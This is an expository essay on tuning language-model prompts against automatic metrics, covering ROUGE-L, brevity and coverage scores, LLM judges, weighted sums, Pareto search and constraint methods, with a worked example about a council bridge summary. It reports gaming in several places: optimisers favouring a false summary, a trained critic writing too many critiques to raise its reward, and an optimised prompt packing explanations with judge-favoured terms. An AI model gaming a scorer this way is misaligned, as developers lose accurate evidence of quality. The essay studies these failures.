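# Optimising prompts against automatic metrics in language generation: conflicting scores, gaming and loss of task fidelity

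## How generated text is scored and how prompts are tuned to the scores

A large language model produces text in response to a prompt, the written instructions that a user or developer gives it. Developers who build a product on such a model, such as a tool that summarises news articles or medical records, can change its output by rewording the prompt without changing the model. They have to judge the output to know whether the new wording is better, and human judging is slow. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of summarisation contests, would take more than 3,000 hours. So developers compute scores by machine instead. Many now also use a program called a prompt optimiser, which tries one version of the prompt after another and keeps whichever scores best. The optimiser raises a proxy score,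 a measurable number that stands in for the quality the developer cares about.

A proxy score can rise while the summaries get no better. In *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) give the example of a request for a short summary of the Apollo 11 mission. One candidate paraphrases the reference summary, which the metric uses for comparison, and says that the "main goal" was to land a crew on the Moon and that the astronauts gathered "moon rocks". Another keeps most of the reference's phrases but has the astronauts land on Mars and collect Martian samples. ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores, would score the Mars summary higher because it repeats phrases such as "primary purpose" where the paraphrase uses synonyms. A developer who switched from a prompt that produced the paraphrase to one that produced the Mars summary would see the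 score rise.

The Apollo case is invented, and Rudd and colleagues report no scores for it, but metrics and readers also disagree about real summaries. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared several models at writing summaries of hospital stays. Google's Gemini did best on the automatic metrics, but the clinician who read the output clearly preferred OpenAI's GPT-4. The clinician rated only three samples, so the study shows that such disagreements occur but not how often.

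### The scores

ROUGE is still the default. *References Matter* (2025) found it in 79% of the summarisation papers at recent editions of three language-technology conferences. The variant called ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts: the longest list of words that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. For a reference of *m* words and a summary of *n* words,

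$$R = \frac{LCS}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{LCS}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference that the summary reproduces. Precision, *P*, is the share of the summary that matches the reference. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. Lin's original formula has a parameter that sets the weight of recall relative to precision; F1 weights them equally. For summaries of several sentences, Lin compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the summary and pools the matches.

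In this example, the reference is the ten-word sentence "the council approved the new bridge after a long debate", and A, B and C are three summaries of the same article. Summary A is "the council approved the bridge". Summary B is the reference with "rejected" in place of "approved". Summary C is the reference followed by ten words of padding, "which is something that many local people will have noticed".

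| Summary | Words | LCS | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L F1 | Coverage | Brevity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and true | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B: one word changed, false | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.75 |
| C: true, with padding | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.667 | 3/3 | 0.25 |

The false summary has by far the higher ROUGE-L score. ROUGE-L counts "rejected" as one missing match out of ten, just as it would a harmless synonym, so "the council backed the new bridge after a long debate" also scores 0.9. Lin's own paper includes a similar example. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5, although it swaps killer and victim. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, because the LCS can include "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both.

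Coverage is the share of required points, or of the source's content, that appears in the output. In the DUC contests, human judges estimated how much of each unit of a human-written summary the candidate's content covered, and the coverage score was the average of those estimates. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) instead prompts a language model to assess how well a summary covers the important information in a post. The coverage column in the table uses a checklist of three points: that the council approved the bridge, that the bridge is new, and that the debate was long. B misses the most important point but still scores higher than A, which contains nothing false. A plain checklist also does not penalise padding or invented content that falls outside its points.

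The brevity score depends on length alone. With a lower limit $L_{\min}$ and an upper limit $L_{\max}$, an output of length $L$ scores

$$b(L) = \begin{cases} 1 & L \le L_{\min} \\ \dfrac{L_{\max}-L}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}} & L_{\min} < L < L_{\max} \\ 0 & L \ge L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The table sets the limits at 5 and 25 words, so B, at ten words, gets (25 − 10)/20 = 0.75. *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this score alongside ROUGE-L on news summaries, but counts tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) rather than words. The score doesn't depend on content, so five words of nonsense or an empty output would get 1.

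Embedding scores such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of words in context, so a synonym can earn credit. But a false statement can also score well, because words with opposite meanings, such as "approved" and "rejected", can have similar representations.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate an output or choose between two, usually against a rubric, the written criteria for the score. A judge with access to the article could catch B outright, which no overlap score can do, but judges make other errors. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran judges for months on contracts, compliance documents and code, and found that they overrated surface signs of quality, such as clean structure and descriptive comments, and underrated defects that become apparent only when one works out what the code will do. In tests on clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence,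 Not Absence* (2026) found that judges also overlook what a note leaves out. Letting an optimiser rewrite the judge's prompt changed the judge's threshold for objecting but did not improve its ability to detect omissions.

### From the score to the prompt

A score can influence a model's output in two ways. The simpler is to write the criteria into the prompt, such as "be faithful to the source, cover the main points, stay under 25 words". *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared a detailed prompt containing explicit quality criteria with a single-sentence instruction, using five models and 120 documents. Human raters preferred human-written summaries to the models' for informativeness 75% of the time with the single-sentence instruction and 71% with the detailed prompt. For faithfulness, they did so 74% and 68% of the time. The models came slightly closer to the human writers with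 the detailed prompt, but it also contained guidance on subject matter and format, so the criteria may not explain the improvement.

An instruction can also target the metric itself. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) did this openly to widen the range of scores in a test of judges. It gave models the human summaries and told them to rephrase these while keeping as many long phrases as possible, so that overlap scores would be higher than models normally reach. Using the same instruction in a product would be gaming ROUGE, which means raising the score by exploiting what it measures badly.

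The other route is to search over prompts without telling the model about the score. People can do this themselves, as in the *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization*, where researchers computed ROUGE-L and BERTScore for each version of a prompt and used the scores, along with their own reading, to decide on the next edit. A prompt optimiser automates that cycle. One iteration of a typical loop, applied to the bridge article and others like it, goes as follows.

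1. The program runs the current prompt, say "Summarise this article in one sentence", on a small set of articles. For the bridge article the model returns summary A.
2. The metric compares each output with its reference, and the program averages the results. A contributes 0.667.
3. A second model receives the weakest outputs and writes a critique, for example that the summaries drop details and stray from the reference wording. Such a critique is a textual gradient, by analogy with the quantity that tells a training algorithm which way to adjust a network.
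4. The second model rewrites the prompt to answer the critique: "Summarise this article in one sentence, include the circumstances, and keep the article's own phrases."
5. The program runs the new prompt on the same articles and keeps it if the average has gone up. Suppose that the model now returns B. Its contribution is 0.9, and if the other articles hold steady the new prompt replaces the old one.

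At no step does anything check what the council decided.

Optimisers differ in their details, and some of these differences affect what gets through. Wahi's loop keeps a rewrite if its pass rate on the training cases is at least as high as before, so a tie is enough, though the rewrite must also pass a set of mechanical checks and a second model's review. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) describes an optimiser that needs examples of success and failure. For summarisation, the paper labels the top 20% of outputs by ROUGE-L "correct" and the bottom 20% "incorrect". Under that rule, the optimiser would treat a summary like B as a correct example if it scored in the top fifth.

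Some loops have no numerical score. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) propose one in *PrefPO*. The program draws two prompts from a pool, and a judge compares their outputs against criteria in plain language. The judge has no access to the prompts, so it assesses only their outputs. A second model then rewrites the losing prompt in line with the judge's comments, and the program adds the new version to the pool. After 15 rounds, the program picks a winner.

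Four optimisers recur in the research. OPRO gives a model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. TextGrad has a model critique the output, then revises the prompt to address the critique, and repeats the process. MIPROv2 generates candidate instructions and worked examples. According to *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), it uses a statistical model of the candidates to find good combinations in fewer trials. GEPA has a model read records of what went wrong and propose new instructions. It keeps a set of prompts with different strengths instead of only the best one. According to *GEPA* (2025), its finished prompts are mostly instructions, while MIPROv2's are mostly examples.

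An optimiser finds a prompt that maximises the declared metric, as *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) tells researchers who screen medical literature. It does not look for a good prompt in general. In such screening, missing a relevant study does more harm than including an irrelevant one, so the paper recommends a metric that gives full credit for a correct decision, partial credit for a false alarm and none for a miss. Commercial tools also let the customer choose the metric. Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* accepts several metrics at once, and the sample settings in *Vertex AI Prompt Optimizer* give correctness a weight of 0.8 and fluency 0.2.

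One system can use both routes. In *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026) describe their entry to a contest in which one task was to turn a patient's long-winded question into a clinician's question of at most 15 words. Their starting prompt told the model to follow "high-scoring question patterns". They then used MIPROv2 to maximise a composite score on 20 development cases, weighted 60% on agreement in meaning with the reference, 25% on preservation of key terms and 15% on question structure. For the largest component they used an LLM judge as a substitute for AlignScore, one of the contest's official metrics, which measures whether one text supports another. The entry came fourth of 13 teams on this task. Yet despite the heavy weight on a substitute for AlignScore, it scored only 15.2 on AlignScore itself, the lowest of the five teams whose results the paper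 lists; the other four ranged from 19.7 to 27.7. We cannot tell from a ranking of teams whether the tuning lowered that score or failed to raise it.

### What a higher score can mean

The usual name for the underlying problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. For prompts, the mechanism fits in one line. Write the score of a prompt *p* as

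$$S(p) = Q(p) + E(p)$$

where *Q* is how well the outputs do the task and *E* is everything else that moves the score. A search for the highest *S* will turn up prompts with a high *Q*, a high *E*, or some of each, and the more prompts it tries the better its chance of hitting on a large *E*.

Part of *E* is luck, because a prompt may happen to suit the 16 articles in the test batch. Using more articles reduces the luck, and a held-out set (test cases the optimiser has no access to) reveals it. The rest of *E* is error in the metric, such as the score of 0.9 for a summary that reverses the council's decision. Neither remedy helps with this error if the same metric scores the held-out cases, because a prompt that produces summaries like B will score just as well on new articles.

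A rise in *S* is therefore compatible with three outcomes: the model does the task better, no better, or worse.

Qi, Zhu and Liang (2025) report a plausible case of real improvement in *UMB@PerAnsSumm 2025*. They summarised answers from medical forums with Llama-3, an open model from Meta, and tuned the prompt on an equal mixture of ROUGE-L, BERTScore and two other measures of similarity to a reference. ROUGE-L rose from 0.328 to 0.346 on the validation data. Two factuality scores that were not in the mixture also rose, AlignScore from 0.315 to 0.370 and SummaC from 0.247 to 0.291. These gains are consistent with better summaries but do not prove that the summaries improved, because both factuality scores, as they describe them, also compare the summary with the reference, and no person rated the results.

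Luck alone can make a prompt appear to improve. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a loop in which a small model rewrote its own instructions for two classification tasks, sorting questions by type and bank customers' queries by topic. When the loop started from an already competent instruction and scored each rewrite on 16 items, the measured gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the measured gains fell to 5.4 and 3.3 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8. Each average comes from four runs, too few to estimate precisely how much the larger batch helps. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, the same loop gained much more on the first task, 37 to 39 points, nearly all of it in the first rewrite. When the starting prompt is already good, most of what is left to find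 is *E* rather than *Q*.

The clearest example of a score rising while the output gets worse comes from model training rather than prompt tuning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for recall, the share of a human critic's points that it reproduced. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its reward rose while its results on independent benchmarks fell.

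With prompts the damage can be harder to classify. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on question-answering tasks whose prompts also set requirements that the metric ignored, such as valid citations and a fixed output format. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, exact-match accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points while citation validity fell by 10.7 to 41.6 points. Validity fell because responses were cut off, not because the citations themselves got worse. The new prompts led the model to reason at length before giving its answer in the required format, and under a 200-token limit between 13.9% and 47.0% of responses ended before any answer appeared. When Han and Kim raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, those failures vanished and accuracy rose further. Whether more accurate answers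 in a broken format count as an improvement depends on whether a person or another program has to read them. This is a question of task fidelity, or how far the output does what the user asked, which the accuracy score does not measure.

Researchers attribute these failures to different causes. Li and colleagues blame optimising for a single score. Because scores such as ROUGE-L and brevity conflict, they argue that developers should map the trade-offs and choose a balance. Wahi blames the scorer, and would let fixed mechanical checks overrule an LLM judge on whether a new prompt is an improvement. Singhal and colleagues blame the way an optimiser rewrites prompts. They found that a judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for gaming the criteria, but only 37% of those from their own method.

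## First view: conflicting scores are trade-offs to be balanced

On the first view, most conflicts between scores arise because people want competing qualities in a text, and somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. For example, a phone alert about the council's vote has room for five words, while a local historian might want fifty. No summary suits both, so a brevity score and a coverage score will conflict even if each measures its own quality perfectly. Li and colleagues note that people judge summaries on coherence, faithfulness, fluency and relevance, and that no single metric captures all four. A developer who optimises only one score in effect gives the others a weight of zero.

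*MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) shows that a quality can deteriorate when it is given zero weight. Its optimiser looks for prompts that are both accurate and cheap to run, and it normally counts the price of every input and output token. When the input price was set to zero, the input more than doubled in length on a set of school maths problems and more than tripled on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The citations that broke in Han and Kim's experiments fit this pattern, since the accuracy score did not reward keeping them intact.

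If trade-offs between scores were the whole problem, developers could solve it by scoring everything that matters and deliberately choosing a balance. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in when the developer chooses the balance.

### Weighted sums and objective collapse

The commonest method is a weighted sum. The developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

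$$S_w = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_k s_k, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_k = 1$$

Commercial optimisers work this way. Google Cloud's can combine up to three metrics, including ROUGE-L. Amazon's accepts only one number per output, so AWS's *Advanced topics and strategies* recommends combining several scores into one. It treats conciseness and completeness as a real trade-off and advises customers who dislike the balance to change the weights.

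Changing the weights doesn't always help a developer who wants a balance between two measures. Suppose that three prompts score 0.9 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.9. The even prompt gets a weighted score of 0.5 under any weights that sum to 1. The lopsided prompts both get 0.55 under equal weights, and any other weights raise one of them, so a weighted sum never selects the even prompt.

Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024), in *MORL-Prompt*, named the resulting problem objective collapse, in which the average looks good because one score has risen a lot while another has fallen. In their main experiment, a small model learned to write prompts that would get GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to turn modern English into Shakespearean English. Three automatic scorers rated the outputs for preserved content, Shakespearean style and positive sentiment. The researchers trained the small model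 on a reward computed from these scores, using their average in one version and their product in another. They repeated the comparison on German-to-English translation, replacing the style score with BLEU, a common measure of word overlap.

| Task | Reward | Content | Style or BLEU | Sentiment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean style | Average | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 | 45.7 |
| Shakespearean style | Product | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 | 42.5 |
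| Translation | Average | 32.1 | 32.0 | 46.4 | 36.8 |
| Translation | Product | 33.0 | 31.7 | 46.5 | 37.0 |

With the average as the reward, the outputs sounded Shakespearean but kept little of what the input said. Using the product instead raised the content score by 15 points and lowered the style score by 21. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore have preferred the outputs that lost the content, by about three points. In translation the two rewards gave almost the same result, probably because content and BLEU both measure closeness to the same reference translation and so seldom conflict. This contrast supports the first view, since the way of combining scores mattered much more where the scores conflicted.

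Multiplication favours balance because one low score lowers the whole product. The products for the three invented prompts are 0.18, 0.25 and 0.18, so the even prompt ranks first. Jafari and colleagues also multiply the scores of each output before averaging over outputs, which penalises a prompt whose outputs each do well on only one score. For example, a prompt might produce faithful but modern sentences half the time, and Shakespearean sentences unrelated to the input the other half. Its average content and style scores could both be respectable, but its average product would be low because no single output does well on both.

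Multiplying the scores also builds in a preference, however, because doubling one score makes up for halving another. The paper gives no evidence that readers would weigh the scores this way. The comparison also favours the product, because Jafari and colleagues report each method at the point in training where its average product was highest. The models are also old. The researchers chose GPT-2 partly because it was weak at the task, which made the results depend more on the prompt, and they limited prompts to five tokens. One successful prompt was "SHALL SHALL hath hath SHALL". A current model can follow a plain request for Shakespearean English, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to it.

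### Choosing after the search

A developer can also postpone the choice until they know the available trade-offs. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The prompts that no other prompt dominates form the Pareto set. All three invented prompts belong to it, including the one with even scores, which no weighted sum would pick.

Researchers compare sets of prompts by their hypervolume. With two scores, each prompt is a point on a graph and defines a rectangle that stretches from the origin to that point. The hypervolume is the area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. For a single prompt, it equals the product of the two scores. The three invented prompts together cover 0.41, and dropping the one with even scores leaves 0.32. A set therefore gets a high hypervolume if its prompts score well and offer varied trade-offs.

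Büssing and colleagues built their optimiser to find a Pareto set of prompts for accuracy and running cost. It keeps a population of prompts, has a model combine and reword them, and varies their worked examples. Testing is the most expensive step, so the program tries each new prompt on a block of 30 cases before adding further blocks. It stops testing a prompt if the most similar one in the current Pareto set dominates it. New prompts used about 90 cases on average, against 300 for NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary method that tests every candidate in full. With the same token budget, the new method examined up to 5.7 times as many prompts.

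They simulated users with 500 different preferences between accuracy and cost. Each simulated user picked a prompt by its scores on the development data, and the researchers then measured how well that prompt did on new cases. Their optimiser beat the NSGA-II version in 8 of 12 combinations of task and model. NSGA-II led in three, and the unoptimised starting prompts did best in the last, news classification with a Mistral model. The most accurate prompts in the sets were not significantly less accurate than those from GEPA, which optimises for accuracy alone, so including cheaper prompts seems to have sacrificed little of the highest accuracy available.

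In *MOPrompt*, Câmara, Luz and colleagues (2025) found a similar saving on a smaller scale. They used NSGA-II to search for short prompts that accurately classified Portuguese film reviews as positive or negative, and compared them with prompts from a search for accuracy alone. With Sabiazinho-3, a model made for Brazilian Portuguese, both searches reached an accuracy of 0.97, but the two-objective search needed 11 tokens instead of 16. With Google's Gemma-2B, the shorter prompt had 12 tokens instead of 19 and an accuracy of 0.85 instead of 0.87. The longer prompt contained an extra clause asking whether the author showed approval or disapproval, which repeats the question. These figures are weak evidence for general use because the researchers selected the prompts and reported the results on the same 100 reviews. With that sample, a difference of 0.02 amounts to two reviews. Savings of five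 and seven tokens are also small compared with the length of a film review.

Both projects concern scores that measure almost directly what the developer wants, since the model's answer is right or wrong and a token has a price. Once a developer knows the accuracy and the cost, the choice between prompts is a matter of preference. Scores for generated text are less direct. Zhao, Yoon and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Pareto Prompt Optimization*, arguing that the exact values of such scores are often unreliable and that comparisons are more trustworthy.

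Their method, ParetoPrompt, therefore ignores the size of score differences. A prompt-writing model generates two prompts for the same input, and the program checks whether one prompt's output dominates the other's. If so, training makes the dominant prompt more likely and the other less likely. If neither dominates, training only discourages a strong preference for either prompt, which preserves different trade-offs. Replacing a score with its square root, for example, would change a weighted sum but none of these comparisons.

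Zhao and colleagues tested ParetoPrompt on rewriting negative restaurant reviews as positive ones, with scores for sentiment, similarity of content and fluency of the prompt itself. The better version of ParetoPrompt reached a hypervolume of 2,406, compared with 1,838 for an evolutionary search based on NSGA-II, 725 for training on the product of the scores and 572 for training on their sum. The product looks much less useful here than it did in Jafari and colleagues' experiments, partly because the two studies measured success differently. Jafari and colleagues judged methods by the average product, which is what their product method maximises. Zhao and colleagues measured the hypervolume of 64 prompts from each method, which favours methods that produce varied prompts. Which method is better may therefore depend on whether a developer needs a single balanced prompt or a range of prompts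 to choose from.

Zhao and colleagues also trained prompts for a set of classification tasks using perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, as a stand-in for grammatical quality. They then evaluated the prompts with a grammar scorer. Compared with training on the grammar scorer itself, hypervolume on Yelp reviews fell from 35.5 to 21.9 for the summed reward, but only from 40.6 to 39.8 for ParetoPrompt. On film reviews from the MR dataset, ParetoPrompt fell further, from 83.0 to 68.3, and it lost almost as much on a set of Yahoo questions. Comparing prompts protects against a stand-in that distorts the size of the differences between them, but not against one that ranks two prompts in the wrong order.

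Pareto methods also become less practical as the number of scores grows, because one prompt then rarely beats another on all of them. Zhao and colleagues warn that this leaves their method with little to learn from. Too few candidates can cause a similar problem. The optimiser in *MAGE* (2026) compares prompts on three measures, including accuracy and length. Three candidates per round differed too little in accuracy for dominance to be a useful filter, but five were enough.

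### Setting a minimum

Sometimes the developer knows one requirement in advance, for instance that summaries must fit on a phone screen. The task is then to find the prompt with the best main score among those that meet a minimum on the other:

$$\max_{x} \; \mu_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu_2(x) \ge \tau$$

Here $\mu_1(x)$ could be the average ROUGE-L of the summaries that prompt $x$ produces, $\mu_2(x)$ their average brevity score, and $\tau$ the minimum. A prompt that meets the minimum is feasible.

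Li and colleagues studied this problem with these two scores. They had Llama-3 write 200 prompts for each of two collections of news articles, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. XSum's reference summaries are one sentence long, while CNN/DailyMail's run to several. After removing irrelevant prompts by hand, they kept pools of 100 and drew smaller pools of 50 and 30 from them. Two models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, wrote the summaries. On a graph of ROUGE-L against brevity, the XSum prompts show a clear trade-off.

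Li and colleagues wanted to find the best feasible prompt without testing every prompt thoroughly. They allowed an average of 3 to 10 test runs per prompt, where one run means summarising one randomly chosen article and computing both scores. Uniform testing divides the runs equally among all the prompts. Their method instead eliminates prompts in rounds. After each round, the program ranks the prompts that seem feasible by ROUGE-L and places the others below them, ordered by brevity. It drops the lowest-ranked prompts and spends the next round's runs on the rest. One version treats each prompt separately. Another uses a small neural network to predict scores from a numerical representation of the prompt's wording, so a run of one prompt also provides information about similar prompts.

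The hardest prompts to eliminate are those that Li and colleagues call deceivers, which beat the best feasible prompt on ROUGE-L but fall short of the minimum on brevity. Suppose that three prompts produce the bridge summaries A, B and C, and that the developer requires a brevity score of at least 0.8. Only A's prompt is feasible, with a brevity score of 1. B's prompt is a deceiver because it scores 0.9 on ROUGE-L, against 0.667 for A's, but its brevity score of 0.75 misses the minimum by 0.05. A few runs on articles that happen to produce shorter summaries could make B's prompt look feasible, and it would then rank first.

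The paper measures how hard it is to tell a prompt $x$ from the best feasible prompt $x^*$ by a gap:

$$\Delta(x) = \min\bigl\{\max\bigl(\tau - \mu_2(x),\; \mu_1(x^*) - \mu_1(x)\bigr),\; \mu_2(x^*) - \tau\bigr\}$$

A prompt is easy to reject if it is far below the minimum or far behind on ROUGE-L. A deceiver is ahead on ROUGE-L, so only its shortfall counts. The last term is the margin by which the best prompt clears the minimum, because a good prompt just above the minimum can look infeasible by chance. In the example, B has a gap of 0.05 and the padded summary C has a gap of 0.2. Li and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of runs needed grows with $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, so halving a deceiver's shortfall can quadruple the testing needed to exclude it. The bound assumes that scores depend linearly on the prompt's features, but neither version in the main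 experiments makes this assumption.

In the experiments, elimination worked much better than uniform testing in two of the four combinations of model and article collection. With pools of 100 prompts and enough runs, elimination reached more than 80% of the best feasible prompt's ROUGE-L for Llama-3 on CNN/DailyMail and more than 90% for Gemma on XSum, while uniform testing reached 20% to 50%. Uniform testing probably scored low because it often picked an infeasible prompt, which counts as zero. For Gemma on XSum with ten runs per prompt, uniform testing averaged 0.044, while the two elimination methods averaged 0.143 and 0.147.

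Results for the other two combinations were weaker. For Llama-3 on XSum, again with 100 prompts and ten runs each, uniform testing reached 0.141 and elimination 0.154 to 0.157, a modest gain. For Gemma on CNN/DailyMail, every method nearly failed, with uniform testing averaging 0.015 and the elimination methods 0.032 and 0.072. With only 50 prompts in that setting, the elimination methods had reached 0.167 and 0.153. The larger pool presumably still contained good prompts, but the testing budget was too small to find them reliably.

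Li and colleagues also count a prompt as a success if its brevity score reaches 90% of the minimum, which would be 0.72 in the bridge example. B would pass, and it would score higher than the best prompt that meets the full minimum. Some of the recovered ROUGE-L may therefore come from prompts like B that narrowly missed the minimum.

When they searched for the whole Pareto set instead, the advantage was smaller. With eight or ten runs per prompt, elimination recovered about 90% of the hypervolume of the true Pareto set, compared with somewhere in the low to mid 80s for uniform testing. All these results measure how efficiently a search finds high values of ROUGE-L and brevity in a given pool, not whether the summaries were good.

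With several requirements at once, fixed weights become harder to manage, and Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, propose adjusting them during the search. (The method is different from the one behind MO-CAPO, despite the name.) They work with agents, models that use tools to complete tasks, and set limits on such things as the number of tool calls, unnecessary requests for human help and the length of the prompt. Each limit has a weight, and the program ranks prompts by

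$$J(p) = R(p) - \sum_{i} \lambda_i \bigl(C_i(p) - \tau_i\bigr)$$

where $R$ is task success, $C_i$ is the average cost of type $i$, $\tau_i$ is its limit and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. If the leading prompts make too many tool calls, the weight on tool calls goes up for the next round. If they stay under the limit, the weight goes down. The model that rewrites the prompts also receives the current weights, so that it can concentrate on the limits under most pressure.

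The researchers tested the method on six combinations of three kinds of agent task and two models. One of the two versions of their method met every limit in all six combinations, while no method with fixed weights or Pareto selection did so in more than one. Dong and colleagues explain that Pareto selection fails because a Pareto set contains the best available compromises, all of which can still break the limits. If the shortest summary in a pool has 30 words, it belongs to the Pareto set even though the phone screen holds only 20.

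This is probably the best evidence for treating conflicts as choices, because the developers set the limits and the prompts met them. But the limits apply to averages, so individual outputs can still exceed them. Dong and colleagues caution that prompt optimisation does not replace hard safeguards where an action is irreversible or the stakes are high. Han and Kim note in their review of earlier work that requirements can also conflict inside the written critique that guides a rewrite. Better weights on the final scores do not necessarily resolve that conflict.

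### Balancing the bridge summaries

The bridge example shows how these methods handle a false candidate. The table presents three ways of combining ROUGE-L and brevity for the prompts that produce A, B and C.

| Summary | ROUGE-L | Brevity score | Equal weights | Weight of 0.6 on ROUGE-L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and true | 0.667 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.80 | 0.667 |
| B: one word changed, false | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.84 | 0.675 |
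| C: true, with padding | 0.667 | 0.25 | 0.458 | 0.50 | 0.167 |

With equal weights, the true summary A scores higher by less than a hundredth of a point. Once the weight on ROUGE-L passes 0.52, the summary that falsely says the council rejected the bridge scores higher. It also scores higher when the metrics are multiplied together. A developer might raise the ROUGE-L weight to 0.6 for a good reason, such as readers' complaints that the summaries left out too much, and would then get a false summary.

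The Pareto set contains A and B. It excludes C, which is true but has the same ROUGE-L score as A and a worse brevity score. A and B together have a hypervolume of 0.842, which drops to 0.667 without B, so a method that rejected B for being false would reach only 79% of the available hypervolume. Setting a minimum brevity score doesn't detect the error either. A minimum of 0.8 excludes B because of its ten-word length, and with a minimum of 0.7, B is the best feasible choice.

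One could object that the pool is unfairly poor, and a larger one with better compromises would have kept the developer from choosing B. Suppose a fourth prompt produces "the council approved the new bridge after debate". This true summary has eight words, a ROUGE-L score of 0.889 and a brevity score of 0.85. It beats B on the product and on any weighted sum that gives ROUGE-L a weight below 0.9. But it does well partly because it reuses the reference's verb. With "backed" in place of "approved", the summary is just as true, but its ROUGE-L score falls to 0.778 and its equal-weight score to 0.814, below B's 0.825.

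The full ten-word sentence with "backed" ties with B on ROUGE-L and, because it is the same length, on brevity too. Any rule that uses only these two scores must therefore treat the true summary and the false one alike, whether it adds the scores, multiplies them, compares them for dominance or checks them against a limit. The weights can set how much length matters relative to overlap with the reference, but they can't reveal an error that affects neither score.

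With the coverage score from the earlier checklist added, the false summary, B, now wins by a wide margin. B covers two of the three points and A only one, so an equal average of ROUGE-L, brevity and coverage gives B 0.772, A 0.667 and C 0.639. All three summaries also enter the Pareto set, since C has the best coverage. This illustrates Zhao and colleagues' warning that dominance becomes rare as the number of scores grows. Coverage would rank the "backed" version above B, because B gets the main point wrong, but that helps only if the search produces the "backed" version.

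Similar cases occur in published experiments. In one of Jafari and colleagues' outputs, "crimes" had become "good deeds", which raised the sentiment score and lowered the content score. The gain in sentiment could offset that loss in the reward, even though the meaning had been reversed. In Zhao and colleagues' restaurant task, an ideal rewrite turns "i will never be back" into "i will be back again", so a content score that suits the task has to rate two sentences with opposite meanings as similar. The same score would be poor at detecting a summary that reverses a council's decision.

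Defenders of the first view can reply that if truth matters, it should have its own score, which the optimiser cannot trade for gains elsewhere. AWS recommends a gate for such requirements, which sets the whole score to zero if an output fails, however well it does on other measures. With a gate for factual accuracy, B would get zero and A would win under any weights. Merely adding factuality as another objective in a Pareto search would not remove B, which would stay in the Pareto set because of its ROUGE-L score. But the gate works only if the factuality scorer detects that B is false and continues to detect such errors once an optimiser starts selecting for outputs that pass.

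## Second view: the scorer should not decide alone what counts as improvement

On the second view, developers shouldn't rely on a gate or any other scorer to keep detecting errors, because a search for higher scores tends to find the cases that the scorer gets wrong. Wahi's central claim, based on running prompt optimisers on ten suites of test cases, is that optimisers exploit a scorer's errors rather than average them out. Nine of the suites consist of contracts and compliance documents, and in the tenth a model rates the quality of 54 code repositories.

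Even purely random errors have this effect, because an optimiser keeps only the top score instead of averaging them all. Suppose that it compares $K$ equally good rewrites on $n$ test cases, and that each measured improvement has an independent, normally distributed error with variance $v/n$. The expected error of the winner is then

$$\kappa_K \sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for 16. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports values of $v$ between about 0.03 and 0.2. At 0.1, with four rewrites and 16 test cases, the winner looks about eight percentage points better than it is. With 256 cases the excess shrinks to two points. Most of Wahi's cases, however, involve errors that the scorer makes every time, such as giving credit for a favourite word.

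### From a scoring error to a worse prompt

In the compliance suites, a model reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a rule, quotes the offending words and explains its decision. Human reviewers had recorded the same three things. A program compared the decisions and quotations directly, and an LLM judge decided whether the two explanations agreed. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in finding defects did not change. According to Wahi, the optimiser found the judge's preference without any pointer to it in the record of edits, because copying the vocabulary was an easier way to pass than analysing the clauses better.

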